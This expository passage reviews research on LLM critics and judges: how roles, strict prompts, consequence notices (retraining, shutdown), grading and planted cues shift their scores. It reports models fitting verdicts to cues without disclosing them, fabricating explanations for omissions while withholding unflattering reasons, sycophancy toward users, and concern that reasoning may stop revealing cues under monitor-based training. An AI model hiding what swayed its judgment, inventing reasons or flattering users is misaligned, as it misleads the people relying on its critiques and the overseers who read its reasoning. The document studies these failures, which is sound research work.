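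Strict reviews scored papers 1.36 points lower on average, but presentation still swayed the models. Versions that emphasised the evidence outscored versions that played it down by 0.46 points under the standard prompt and 0.72 points under the strict one. Li, Wang and colleagues do not conclude that strictness makes models more sensitive to presentation, because the effect varied between models and kinds of rewriting. Still, directly telling models to disregard presentation did not reliably reduce its influence.

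### Whether scores respond to flaws

Correlations with human ratings show discernment only indirectly. A more direct test is to damage a paper and see whether its score falls. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, did this with 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. They had GPT-4o remove or obscure important technical details, exaggerate the paper's novelty, or add typos and disorganised text. GPT-4o then reviewed both versions of each paper.

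Removing technical details lowered the overall score by 0.07 points out of 10, and each of the other changes lowered it by 0.04. The presentation score fell significantly, but the soundness score did not, even when the missing details concerned the methods. This suggests that the model sometimes treated a gap in the method as unclear writing. In the breathing study, a critic would make the same mistake if a draft omitted how students joined the session and the critic only asked the author to "describe the procedure more clearly".

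This test may underestimate what a model can detect. The edits had to keep the paper plausible, and some may have removed details that hardly mattered to its conclusions. GPT-4o is also much less capable than current models, although newer AI reviewers have missed many planted errors too.

Li, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o write an overall verdict on a paper from several reviews of it. When they changed one review's conclusion from a positive recommendation to a strong rejection, the verdict fell by 1.65 points if the prompt asked only for an overall score, by 0.58 if it also asked for brief justifications, and by 0.01 if it asked for a separate score on each aspect of the paper. A harsh conclusion could therefore matter far more than a missing method, depending on what the prompt asked for. This makes hostile roles risky when one model summarises other models' reviews, because a confident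 rejection may sway the summary even if no flaw supports it.

Models also show poor discernment by over-rating weak papers. Qin and colleagues compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, on the same 7,083 papers. The models' scores were 2.4 to 3.2 points too high on the papers that human reviewers rated lowest, and 1.2 to 1.7 points too high on middling papers. On the best papers, some models scored too high and others too low.

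Part of this pattern would appear even if the critic weren't especially lenient toward weak papers. A critic that gave every paper a 6 would over-rate a paper that deserved a 3 by three points and under-rate one that deserved an 8 by two. A strict role can't fix this, because a critic that gave every paper a 4 instead would over-rate the weak paper by only one point but under-rate the strong one by four. To improve both scores, the critic has to distinguish the weak paper from the strong one.

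Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, tried to prevent inflated scores with a demanding prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and gave it an example paper for each possible score, on which all human reviewers had agreed. Across 1,441 papers, the model still overrated the weaker ones, while its ratings of stronger papers were closer to the human ones. Its ratings also depended heavily on the stance it was instructed to take.

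How strict a role should be depends on how strict the model already is. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), most of the 12 models tested over-rated papers, by up to 2.43 points, but GPT-5.4 and its smaller version under-rated them. A strict role would probably bring many of the other models closer to human scores and move these two further away.

In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed 504 papers with the same prompt, and their average scores ranged from 3.55 for GPT-5.5 to 8.02 for Qwen3 VL. This gap is more than three times as large as the effect of the strict prompt in the rewriting experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a paper that the conference had accepted a higher score than a rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its scores followed bell curves, this would correspond to a d′ of about 0.8. Acceptance is only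 a rough guide to quality, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model detects flaws.

### When wording matters little

In other experiments, changes in wording had little effect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote papers in more and less confident language while trying to keep their content the same. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 126 of them under a detailed prompt and several shorter ones. Only the detailed prompt warned against giving vague sections the benefit of the doubt.

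With the detailed prompt and two of the shorter ones, the confident version scored higher on 35% to 41% of papers and lower on only 4% to 6%. The advantage of confident writing therefore hardly depended on the prompt. But the model's scores rose a little as the instructions became shorter. In another comparison of papers rewritten to sound like native or non-native English, the average rose from 4.3 with the detailed prompt to 4.7 with the barest one. Both results fit the pattern in DeepSeek-V3.2's scores, where the instructions affected the overall level more than which kinds of writing scored higher.

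Telling the model to give substantial weight to linguistic style did change what it rewarded. It scored the native-sounding version higher on 44% of papers and lower on 10%, compared with 17% and 21% under the detailed prompt. It may be easier to make a model consider something new than to make it ignore something it already considers, as the strict prompt tried to do with presentation.

Roles can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025), models debated multiple-choice questions and another model judged the debate. The judge's role had eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if that lowers accuracy. On a test of common sense, two combinations of debaters reached about 86% to 87% accuracy whichever role the judge had.

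This doesn't show that an agreeable critic is harmless, because the judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers. When they disagreed, no choice could please them all, whereas a critic scoring a paper can be lenient by giving it a higher score. The roles mattered more for the debaters, who could give up a correct answer to avoid conflict. They usually did worst with very agreeable roles and best with a mixture of more and less agreeable ones. On a harder test, the best and worst combinations for one pair of models differed by 5.9 percentage points, though picking the extremes from dozens of combinations exaggerates the difference.

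Accuracy can also stay the same while strictness changes. The neutral and strict critics in the invented example both judge 70 of the 100 passages correctly, but the neutral one mostly misses flaws and the strict one mostly raises false alarms. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measures this with a *leniency* rate, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. The neutral critic's leniency rate is 67% and the strict critic's is 33%.

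Ten recent models compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions with the verified correct answers and judged whether they matched. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one that had detailed criteria, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. The longer prompt lowered leniency in nine of the ten models but hardly changed accuracy.

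The drop of 28.9 points concerns very few answers. A judge with average accuracy makes 21 mistakes on 600 questions. With the minimal prompt, about 17 of these would be wrong answers that it passed, and with the long prompt about 11. The prompt therefore changed the balance of errors on roughly 1% of the answers. These judges also had the correct answers. A critic of the breathing study has no answer key, so its threshold probably affects many more decisions.

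The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. Almost all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were wrong answers that it accepted, perhaps because a model from the same company had written them. Reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were, and compared the ratings with those of human participants. A detailed prompt did more than shift the level of the ratings. Agreement with the human ratings rose from 0.910 to 0.941 (where 1 is perfect) for toxicity, on which people disagreed more, and stayed at about 0.96 for positivity. Explaining what each score means may thus improve a critic's judgment where the standard is unclear.

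Even the numbers on the scale can make a judge harsher. Judges rated sentences as more toxic on a scale from −3 to 3 than on one from 1 to 7, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. In the most extreme case, changing the scale moved the average by 0.93 points on the 1-to-7 scale. Comparisons between strict and lenient critics should therefore use the same scale for both.

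### Stated confidence

A role can also change how sure a critic sounds. Researchers often measure whether stated confidence is justified with the *expected calibration error*. They sort claims into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct claims in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share correct − average confidence|.

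Suppose a critic raises 20 objections. It assigns 90% confidence to ten of them, and six of those are correct, a gap of 30 percentage points. It assigns 60% confidence to the other ten, and five are correct, a gap of 10 points. The groups are the same size, so the expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 20 points.

A critic can have a low error even when its stated confidence isn't useful. If the critic had called all 20 objections 55% certain, its error would be zero, because 11 of the 20 are correct. But the author couldn't tell from those confidence levels which objections to take more seriously. The measure also leaves out the direction of a gap, so an overconfident critic and an underconfident one can get the same result.

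Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested how roles affect stated confidence. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten science questions, from high-school to expert level, and asked how many they could answer correctly. The models gave higher estimates when playing an expert and lower ones when playing a layman, though their accuracy was similar. Roles based on race, gender or age also changed confidence in stereotypical ways. For instance, the models were less confident when playing a woman than when playing people of other genders.

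If this carries over to critique, an expert reviewer role could make a model more confident in its objections without making them more accurate. A lay role could make the model less confident, so that an author dismisses a valid objection because the critic sounds unsure. In both cases, the reader would treat confidence that depends on the role as evidence of whether the objection is valid.

Xu and colleagues also tried asking for confidence separately from answers. In a quiz-style prompt, the model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In their new method, one prompt asked only for the estimate and another asked for the answers. They suggest that producing an answer makes it harder to judge how difficult the question is. The table shows each method's expected calibration error in percentage points, with the quiz-style prompt first.

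| Model | Average of nine sets | Expert chemistry | College biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.7 → 14.5 | 47.2 → 22.2 | 5.0 → 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.7 → 13.8 | 52.8 → 21.7 | 7.9 → 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 → 13.2 | 30.6 → 16.1 | 5.0 → 3.6 |

These averages come from the results for the nine sets of questions because the paper's summary column appears to swap the figures for Claude and GPT-4o. Asking separately greatly reduced the error on expert chemistry, where the models answered fewer than 40% correctly and had been very overconfident. On college biology, where they got about 90% right or more, it increased the error for two of the three models. The method may therefore have worked partly by lowering the models' confidence on all questions, much as a strict prompt lowers scores. Only GPT-4o's estimates also followed the difficulty of the questions more closely.

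The method is hard to apply directly to critique, because a critic can't estimate its confidence in an objection it hasn't thought of. A user could instead show each objection to the model in a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be correct. But the model would be judging an objection that already exists, which differs from what Xu and colleagues tested.

All three of their models are old, but nearly all 12 models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* still reported inflated confidence when reviewing papers, including models that scored them too harshly. A strict critic can therefore be as overconfident as a lenient one.

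There is less evidence that expert roles still raise confidence. In Qin and colleagues' comparison of ten prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 also rated its confidence in each review from 1 to 5. Its average confidence varied by only 0.027 points across the prompts, including the expert, critical and quick ones, while the average score it gave the papers varied by 1.4 points. The model was about equally confident whether it over-rated papers by a point and a half or hardly at all. These ratings don't show whether its confidence was justified, because a 4 out of 5 isn't a probability that can be checked against the share of claims that were correct.

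## Consequences, grading and undisclosed influence

A prompt can make a critic more lenient without giving it a lenient role. Suppose the breathing abstract arrives with the remark "The journal rejects any paper you score below 5." The remark adds no information about the students, but it implies that a score of 3 would lead to rejection. The critic can also face consequences itself, for instance when an editor grades its reviews, and sometimes a user just mentions what the scores are for. If such a remark changes the critique, a reader who sees only the finished text depends on the critic to disclose its influence.

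### Consequences for the work

*Context Over Content* tested what happens when a verdict has consequences for the AI model that produced the work. The researchers fixed a set of 1,520 answers in advance so that every judge saw the same texts. The set was divided equally among good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline ones. One borderline answer accurately described dangerous reactions between household chemicals but left out the safety advice.

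Three model judges labelled each answer "safe" or "unsafe" under four prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three added one short notice, saying either that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, that such models would be shut down permanently, or that models with consistently high scores would reach millions of users. The table shows the percentage of borderline answers each judge called unsafe, for two collections of harmful requests.

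| Judge and collection | No notice | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

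In the paper's main result, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 33.1% to 23.3% under the deployment notice. The researchers had expected the notice to make judges stricter, because a harmful model does more damage if millions of people use it. They suspect that any mention of high stakes sets off a trained habit of avoiding conflict.

Averaged over all judges, notices and kinds of answer, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2.7 percentage points in HarmBench but only 0.5 in WildGuard. In WildGuard, the deployment notice made DeepSeek-R1 stricter on all four kinds of answer. The paper's summary reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the two collections together, but its detailed results average only about 1.6.

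The paper also counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but that total includes comparisons in which nothing changed. Its detailed tables show 46 comparisons where "unsafe" verdicts fell, 16 where they rose and 10 with no change. Falls still clearly outnumber rises, but the comparisons aren't independent. Each figure measured without a notice is the baseline for three comparisons, so one unusually strict baseline would look like three cases of leniency.

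The count leaves out a third collection of general questions, MT-Bench. On it, the deployment notice cut DeepSeek-V3's "unsafe" verdicts on flawed answers from 73.8% to 61.3%, a larger drop than the headline result. But every notice raised the same judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on refusals, which was already 55% without a notice. Refusing a harmless question is unhelpful rather than dangerous, so the judge may have applied "unsafe" to bad answers in general.

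A judge that becomes more lenient may simply need more evidence before it objects. Under the retraining notice, Qwen2.5 also called fewer of the good HarmBench answers unsafe (7.3%, down from 10.0%). Its ability to tell good answers from borderline ones, measured by d′, stayed at 1.0. For the other two judges, d′ changed by less than 0.1. Under the deployment notice, d′ fell from 0.9 to 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.8 to 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3, but with 150 answers of each kind, drops of this size could be due to chance. Most of the effect therefore resembles that of a lenient role.

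It is less clear that the consequences caused the drop in "unsafe" verdicts. The notices began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described a safety audit or a monitoring programme. No condition added a notice of similar length without consequences, so the added text itself could have had an effect. If the judges were sparing other models from harm, the shutdown notice should have had the largest effect, but in the detailed results it lowered "unsafe" verdicts by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the retraining notice. The judges were assessing the safety of AI answers, so the results may not carry over to critiques of a person's paper. An experiment on critique could tell the critic that a low score means rejection, that it means a free round of revision, or, as a control, only that the journal appears monthly.

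### Reviewers who are graded

*Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference where the reviewers themselves faced consequences, unlike the judges in *Context Over Content*. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the area chair and six reviewers: a careful expert, a strict critic, a confident bluffer who read only part of the paper, an optimist, a consensus-seeker and a skimmer.

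The simulation ran for 30 rounds of two papers each. Three reviewers assessed each paper, read each other's reviews and could then revise their own. The chair then accepted or rejected the paper and graded the reviews. The highest-graded reviewer gained 100 rating points and the lowest-graded lost 100, in a simplified version of the Elo ratings used in chess. In the table, precision is the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance, and recall is the share of deserving papers that the chair accepted.

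| Who saw the ratings | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| The chair | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| The chair and the reviewers | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

When only the chair saw the ratings, the reviewers had no feedback to respond to. The improvement from 0.55 to 0.67 must therefore come from the chair giving more weight to reviewers with a good record, or from chance. It doesn't show whether being graded makes a reviewer more careful.

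The last row tests that, and its gain is tiny. The figures fit 60 decisions, with 22 papers that deserved acceptance. When only the chair saw the ratings, it accepted 19 of those 22 and wrongly accepted 17 others. When the reviewers saw them too, it accepted 14 of the 22 and wrongly accepted 10 others. By accepting 24 papers instead of 36, the chair got only two more decisions right. Rejecting all 60 would have given an accuracy of 0.63. By these counts, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 1.0, so showing reviewers their ratings seems to have made the chair stricter but no better at identifying the papers that deserved acceptance.

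The reviewers who saw their ratings also received a short memory, which they updated after each round to try to raise their rating. The strict critic and the bluffer recovered some of the points they had lost without this feedback. Huang and colleagues saw changes mainly in tone, confidence and what the reviewers chose to mention, with no consistent improvement in substance. This is their interpretation of the reviews, since they report no separate score for substance. The GPT-5.2 debaters who received a monitoring notice likewise changed their presentation more than their arguments.

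Tetlock's theory suggests why. His participants expected only one conversation with an unknown partner, whereas a reviewer graded after every round can gradually learn what the chair likes. The chair then becomes a known audience, and pleasing it takes less work than finding another flaw. Suppose the chair keeps giving high grades to reviews of the breathing study that sound certain and use statistical terms. A reviewer can do both next time without asking how the students ended up in their groups.

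The reviewers here could learn the chair's taste in reviews, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters, who switched sides to suit a judge, had information about the judge's opinion on the question itself. The chair never checked whether a verdict had proved right, so the grading was closer to process accountability than to outcome accountability. Because the chair ranked the three reviews against each other, a weak review could earn 100 points by looking better than two weaker ones.

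The careful expert earned the highest rating in both versions with visible ratings, and the skimmer did badly throughout, so the chair's taste wasn't arbitrary. But the same model wrote and graded the reviews, which may have made its preferences unusually easy to satisfy. Researchers could test whether learning the chair's preferences causes the change in style by comparing reviews written for a permanent chair with reviews written when a chair with different tastes takes over after each round. If the theory is right, reviewers should put more effort into substance when the chair keeps changing.

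### Knowing how a score will be used

A user may also explain what a score is for without rewarding or punishing anyone. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. The model read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls with investors and scored each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In one version, an extra sentence in the prompt explained that the score would later help predict the company's stock return for that month.

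The researchers then tested how well the scores predicted returns. For each month, they calculated the profit from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and betting against the fifth with the lowest. The model's training data ended on October 1, 2023, so the data could have included information about what happened to the companies before that date, but not after.

| Monthly gain | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
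|---|---|---|
| Purpose not mentioned | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Purpose mentioned | 1.552% | 2.269% |

Mentioning the purpose helped only where the model might already have known the outcome. If it had made the model read more carefully, the advantage should have continued after the training cutoff. The comparison covers only three years, but Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemini 2.5, whose training data ended later, and in a task where models scored competition between companies to help predict earnings.

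In one example, GPT-5 scored First Republic Bank for April 2023. When the prompt gave the purpose, its written reasoning mentioned the bank's failure on May 1, after the period in question, and it gave a score of −0.55. Without the purpose, its written reasoning kept to the transcript and it gave a score of 0.3.

Hinting at the purpose increased predictive power before the cutoff about as much as stating it explicitly. The hint was a short exchange, placed before the task, in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model gave a cautious answer. In another version, the researchers stated the purpose but told the model to check its score for hindsight and correct it. This reduced the extra predictive power by about 45%, and what remained was only weakly significant.

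Hindsight is appropriate when someone wants the best possible estimate of a company's past returns, because the model should then use all the information it has. But Cao and colleagues asked for a measure of sentiment, which they could combine with other evidence only if it didn't already reflect the outcome.

The same could happen with critique. Suppose a researcher asks a model to score published psychology papers and adds, "We will use your scores to predict which findings held up when others repeated the study." If the model's training data included some of the failed replications, it may mark those papers down. Its scores would then look well calibrated on famous old studies, yet it might be no better at judging the new breathing study. The risk is particularly high when researchers test AI reviewers on old conference submissions, because the training data may include the acceptance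 decisions. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, which did not test critique, one sentence about the purpose was enough to make a model look better on old cases than it would be on new ones.

### Testing whether critics disclose a cue

GPT-5 mentioned the bank's failure in its reasoning, but its answer was only a number, −0.55. A reader who saw only the answer could not have known where it came from. To look for undisclosed influence, researchers add a cue that shouldn't matter, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls it *rationalization bias* when a judge fits both its verdict and its explanation to a cue instead of to the text.

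Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied this test to six model judges. Each judge read two texts, picked the better one and gave a brief reason. The researchers used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories, and attached invented labels. For example, they labeled one text as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

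The *verdict shift rate* is the difference the swap makes. If a judge picks the first text in 65 of 100 pairs when it is labelled 2025 and in 35 when it is labelled 1950, the shift is 30 percentage points. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that refer to the label. These are the results for the date labels, in percent:

| Judge | Shift, factual | Acknowledged, factual | Shift, stories | Acknowledged, stories |
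|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |

Claude 3 Haiku shifted most in response to date labels, favouring supposedly newer stories by 71 points and never mentioning the date. Judges also favoured texts supposedly written by people over texts supposedly written by AI, and acknowledged this in at most 2% of explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper with the same two measures, had found no acknowledgment at all. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are exceptions, mentioning the author's supposed education in 58% and 76% of their explanations on factual questions.

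Both models mentioned the labels much less often when they judged stories, although the labels still affected their choices. Qwen3 preferred stories by "educated" authors by 74 points but mentioned education in only 13% of explanations. It can evidently mention such labels, so something else probably explains why it rarely did so for stories. One possibility is that a date seems an acceptable reason to prefer one account of a scientific fact, since the older one could be outdated, but a poor reason to prefer a story.

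Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, either. On factual questions, the author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Similarly, a critique of the breathing study might include the sentence "I have taken the rejection threshold into account" even if the threshold made no difference to the score.

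### What a rate of zero can establish

*Context Over Content* also ran a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found no acknowledgment of the three notices in the 4,560 judgments made under them. The paper concludes that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias.

The search could have missed a paraphrase such as "a harsh verdict would be bad for this system". More worryingly, the search may not have worked as intended. The list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Thousands of passages about dangerous chemicals and other harmful subjects ought to contain some of these words by chance, even if the judge ignored the notice. A result of exactly zero is therefore suspicious, and someone should read a sample of the reasoning before relying on that result.

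Even if the search were sound, finding zero mentions in 4,560 explanations would be hard to interpret, because a critic needs to disclose a cue only when it changes the verdict. In the headline result, about 15 of 150 verdicts changed. Across HarmBench and WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1's average shift was under 2 points, so if the changes all went in one direction, a judge that disclosed every decisive influence might mention the notice in about one explanation in 60. Zero is still too few, but it should be compared with several dozen expected mentions, not thousands.

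The results on date labels are stronger evidence. GPT-4o's shift of 30 points means that the labels determined its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs. A judge that disclosed every such case would mention the date in at least 30% of its explanations, but GPT-4o never did. However, Marioriyad and colleagues asked only for a brief explanation of why one text was better. A judge could read this as a question about the texts and leave out the label, just as a referee doesn't list everything that might have affected their mood.

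Attributing a single changed verdict to a cue is also risky. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had a model judge compare the answers of two closely matched models, then repeated the identical comparison. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points between runs, but 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed. If the breathing study gets a 3 without the rejection threshold and a 5 with it, and the critic doesn't mention the threshold, the critic may have hidden its influence or the score may have changed by chance. The user would have to run both prompts many times to find out.

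Other experiments have found much higher rates of acknowledgment. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate for hints designed to trigger sycophancy was 53.9%, one of the lowest among the hint types. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that they tended to mention a cue even when they could have used it silently. The researchers warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

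The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on the detection method. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For the sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. A keyword search is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether critics disclose an influence.

### Dishonesty or lack of self-knowledge

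An undisclosed influence makes a critique less honest, but it doesn't mean the model lied. To lie, the model would need to have some record of the influence and give a different account. Without such a record, it could write a false explanation that is still the best one available to it.

Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, and the gap seems to support this. But reasoning texts are usually much longer than answers, so a keyword is more likely to appear in them. A model may also leave the hint out of its answer because nobody asked about it.

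Asking the model directly avoids part of this problem. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They inserted a thought into each model's reasoning, written as if it were the model's own, that gave a reason to leave out an obvious candidate. In one version, the reason for avoiding Einstein was hatred for humans. In a milder one, it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The models named the obvious candidate more than 99% of the time without an inserted thought, and between 7% and 44% of the time with one.

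The researchers then asked why the candidate was missing. This table shows how often each model gave the inserted reason as its own:

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The other answers often contained an invented explanation, for example that the list was meant to cover a range of scientific fields. At least some of the models could still read the inserted thought, because one reply described it quite accurately and called it a critical error. All three models admitted the plausible reason far more often than the extreme one, which is consistent with withholding reasons that made them look bad. Hao and colleagues also report strong internal activity linked to sycophancy and deception during the invented explanations.

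This is the best evidence here for something like dishonesty, but it has weaknesses. The thought wasn't the model's own, so the model was partly right to disown it. The researchers also seem to have asked the question after every response, including those that named the candidate. DeepSeek-R1 still named the candidate in 43.6% of its responses to the plausible reason, so those had no omission to explain. If all its admissions came from the remaining responses, the admission rate among those would be about 63% instead of 35%.

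An inserted thought is also a much more explicit influence than most audience cues. A critic that wrote "a 3 would mean rejection, so I'll give it a 5" could report that sentence when explaining its score. But the threshold might instead make the critic slightly more charitable about the volunteers, then about the missing marks, then about the advice to all universities. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes this possibility for hints, whose effect may build up over many small steps without being mentioned. The final explanation could then repeat every step of the reasoning accurately and still omit the threshold's influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. That is a fair defence of the model, but it wouldn't help an editor who needed to know why the score was a 5.

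Models may have some limited knowledge of what influenced them. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small experiment published on a personal website, asked two Claude models for numerical estimates after giving them a misleading figure. One prompt included the claim that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million, about three times the true number. When asked to list anything that "could bias" their estimate, the models named the misleading figure almost every time, even on questions where it usually had no effect. When asked what had actually changed their estimate, they named it less than 10% of the time.

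Those rarer reports carried some information. The models named the figure in 10 of the 24 trials (41.7%) in which their estimate had moved noticeably towards it, compared with 15 of the 336 trials (4.5%) in which it hadn't. Those 15 reports are doubtful, and the models didn't report the other 14 cases of apparent influence. The number of affected trials is small, and some of those estimates may have moved by chance. If critique works similarly, an editor who asks whether the rejection threshold could have affected a score will nearly always get a yes. Asking whether it did affect the score would be more informative, but the critic would still fail to report many cases in which it did.

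## Prompt and process designs that make critique more rigorous

A model often can't report whether a remark such as "I wrote this" changed its verdict. Comparing that verdict with one the same model gives without the remark is more reliable.

### Hiding the cue from a copy of the model

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave models a tool for making this comparison themselves. With the breathing abstract, *self-blinding* would work like this:

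1. The user pastes in the abstract and writes, "I wrote this. Please score it out of 10."
2. The model writes a new prompt that contains the abstract and the request for a score, but not the remark about authorship.
3. It sends this prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which can't see the original conversation.
4. The copy gives the abstract a score, say 3.
5. The model compares this with the score it was inclined to give and then answers the user.

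Christian and Mazor tested GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contained both people's accounts and labelled one of them as the user's. Swapping the labels showed how much a model favoured the user regardless of the merits. The researchers measured this in log-odds, where each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The swap moved GPT-4.1's preference by 9.3 in the user's favour and Qwen's by 16.1.

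Telling the models not to be sycophantic worked badly. Qwen's bias stayed above 11, while GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other person by 5.9. Showing the models a blinded copy's answer left a much smaller bias than any instruction did. The researchers had to write the blinded prompts for this test because the models rarely consulted a copy about disputes on their own and, when they did, often sent it too little information.

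GPT-4.1 followed its copy 79% of the time and Qwen 85%. Both did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83% versus 76% for GPT-4.1, and 94% versus 89% for Qwen). Qwen's overall rate of 85% is lower than both of these rates, so the figures must cover different prompts or contain an error.

An override is informative because the model already has the answer it would have given without the cue, so its error can't be due merely to failing to predict that answer. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. This may go too far, since a model that gave some weight to the copy and some to its original inclination would show the same pattern without any intention to please. Still, an editor who sees a 3 from the copy and a 5 from the critic knows to ask for a reason. There may be a good one, such as the longer prompt mentioning that the journal had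 checked the students' earlier marks.

### Deleting a cue or asking the model to ignore it

Christian and Mazor also gave the models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to award a scholarship, and varied the person's race and gender. The table shows how far each model's answers were, on average, from those it gave when the prompt omitted both. A distance of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and 3.85 would raise it to 98%.

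| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender only | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind ones. Even the redacted version didn't help while the original was still in the conversation. It is therefore better to delete "I wrote this" and start a new conversation, which takes no extra effort and produces the blind answer directly.

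Self-blinding needs at least one extra model call and makes the user wait longer. It is more useful when the cues are scattered through a long conversation, or when the user wants to know whether a cue matters. The prompt sent to the copy must also leave out the cues. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of its prompts to a copy of itself, and Qwen did so in 78%. A model giving critique could similarly delete "I wrote this" but leave "my volunteers". Neither method removes the reader a model assumes by default, and Christian and Mazor did not test either one on critique.

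### Resisting wrong peers and listening to right ones

Other reviewers' verdicts are harder to deal with because they may be evidence. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models on questions they had first answered alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of a model's correct answers and four reversed 22.8%. On short factual questions without answer options, four wrong peers reversed 71.0%.

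Peers who said they were "absolutely certain" reversed 18.6% of correct MMLU answers, fewer than peers who simply stated their answer. A one-line reason raised the figure to 24.9%, although the reason was only that the answer fitted "the standard interpretation".

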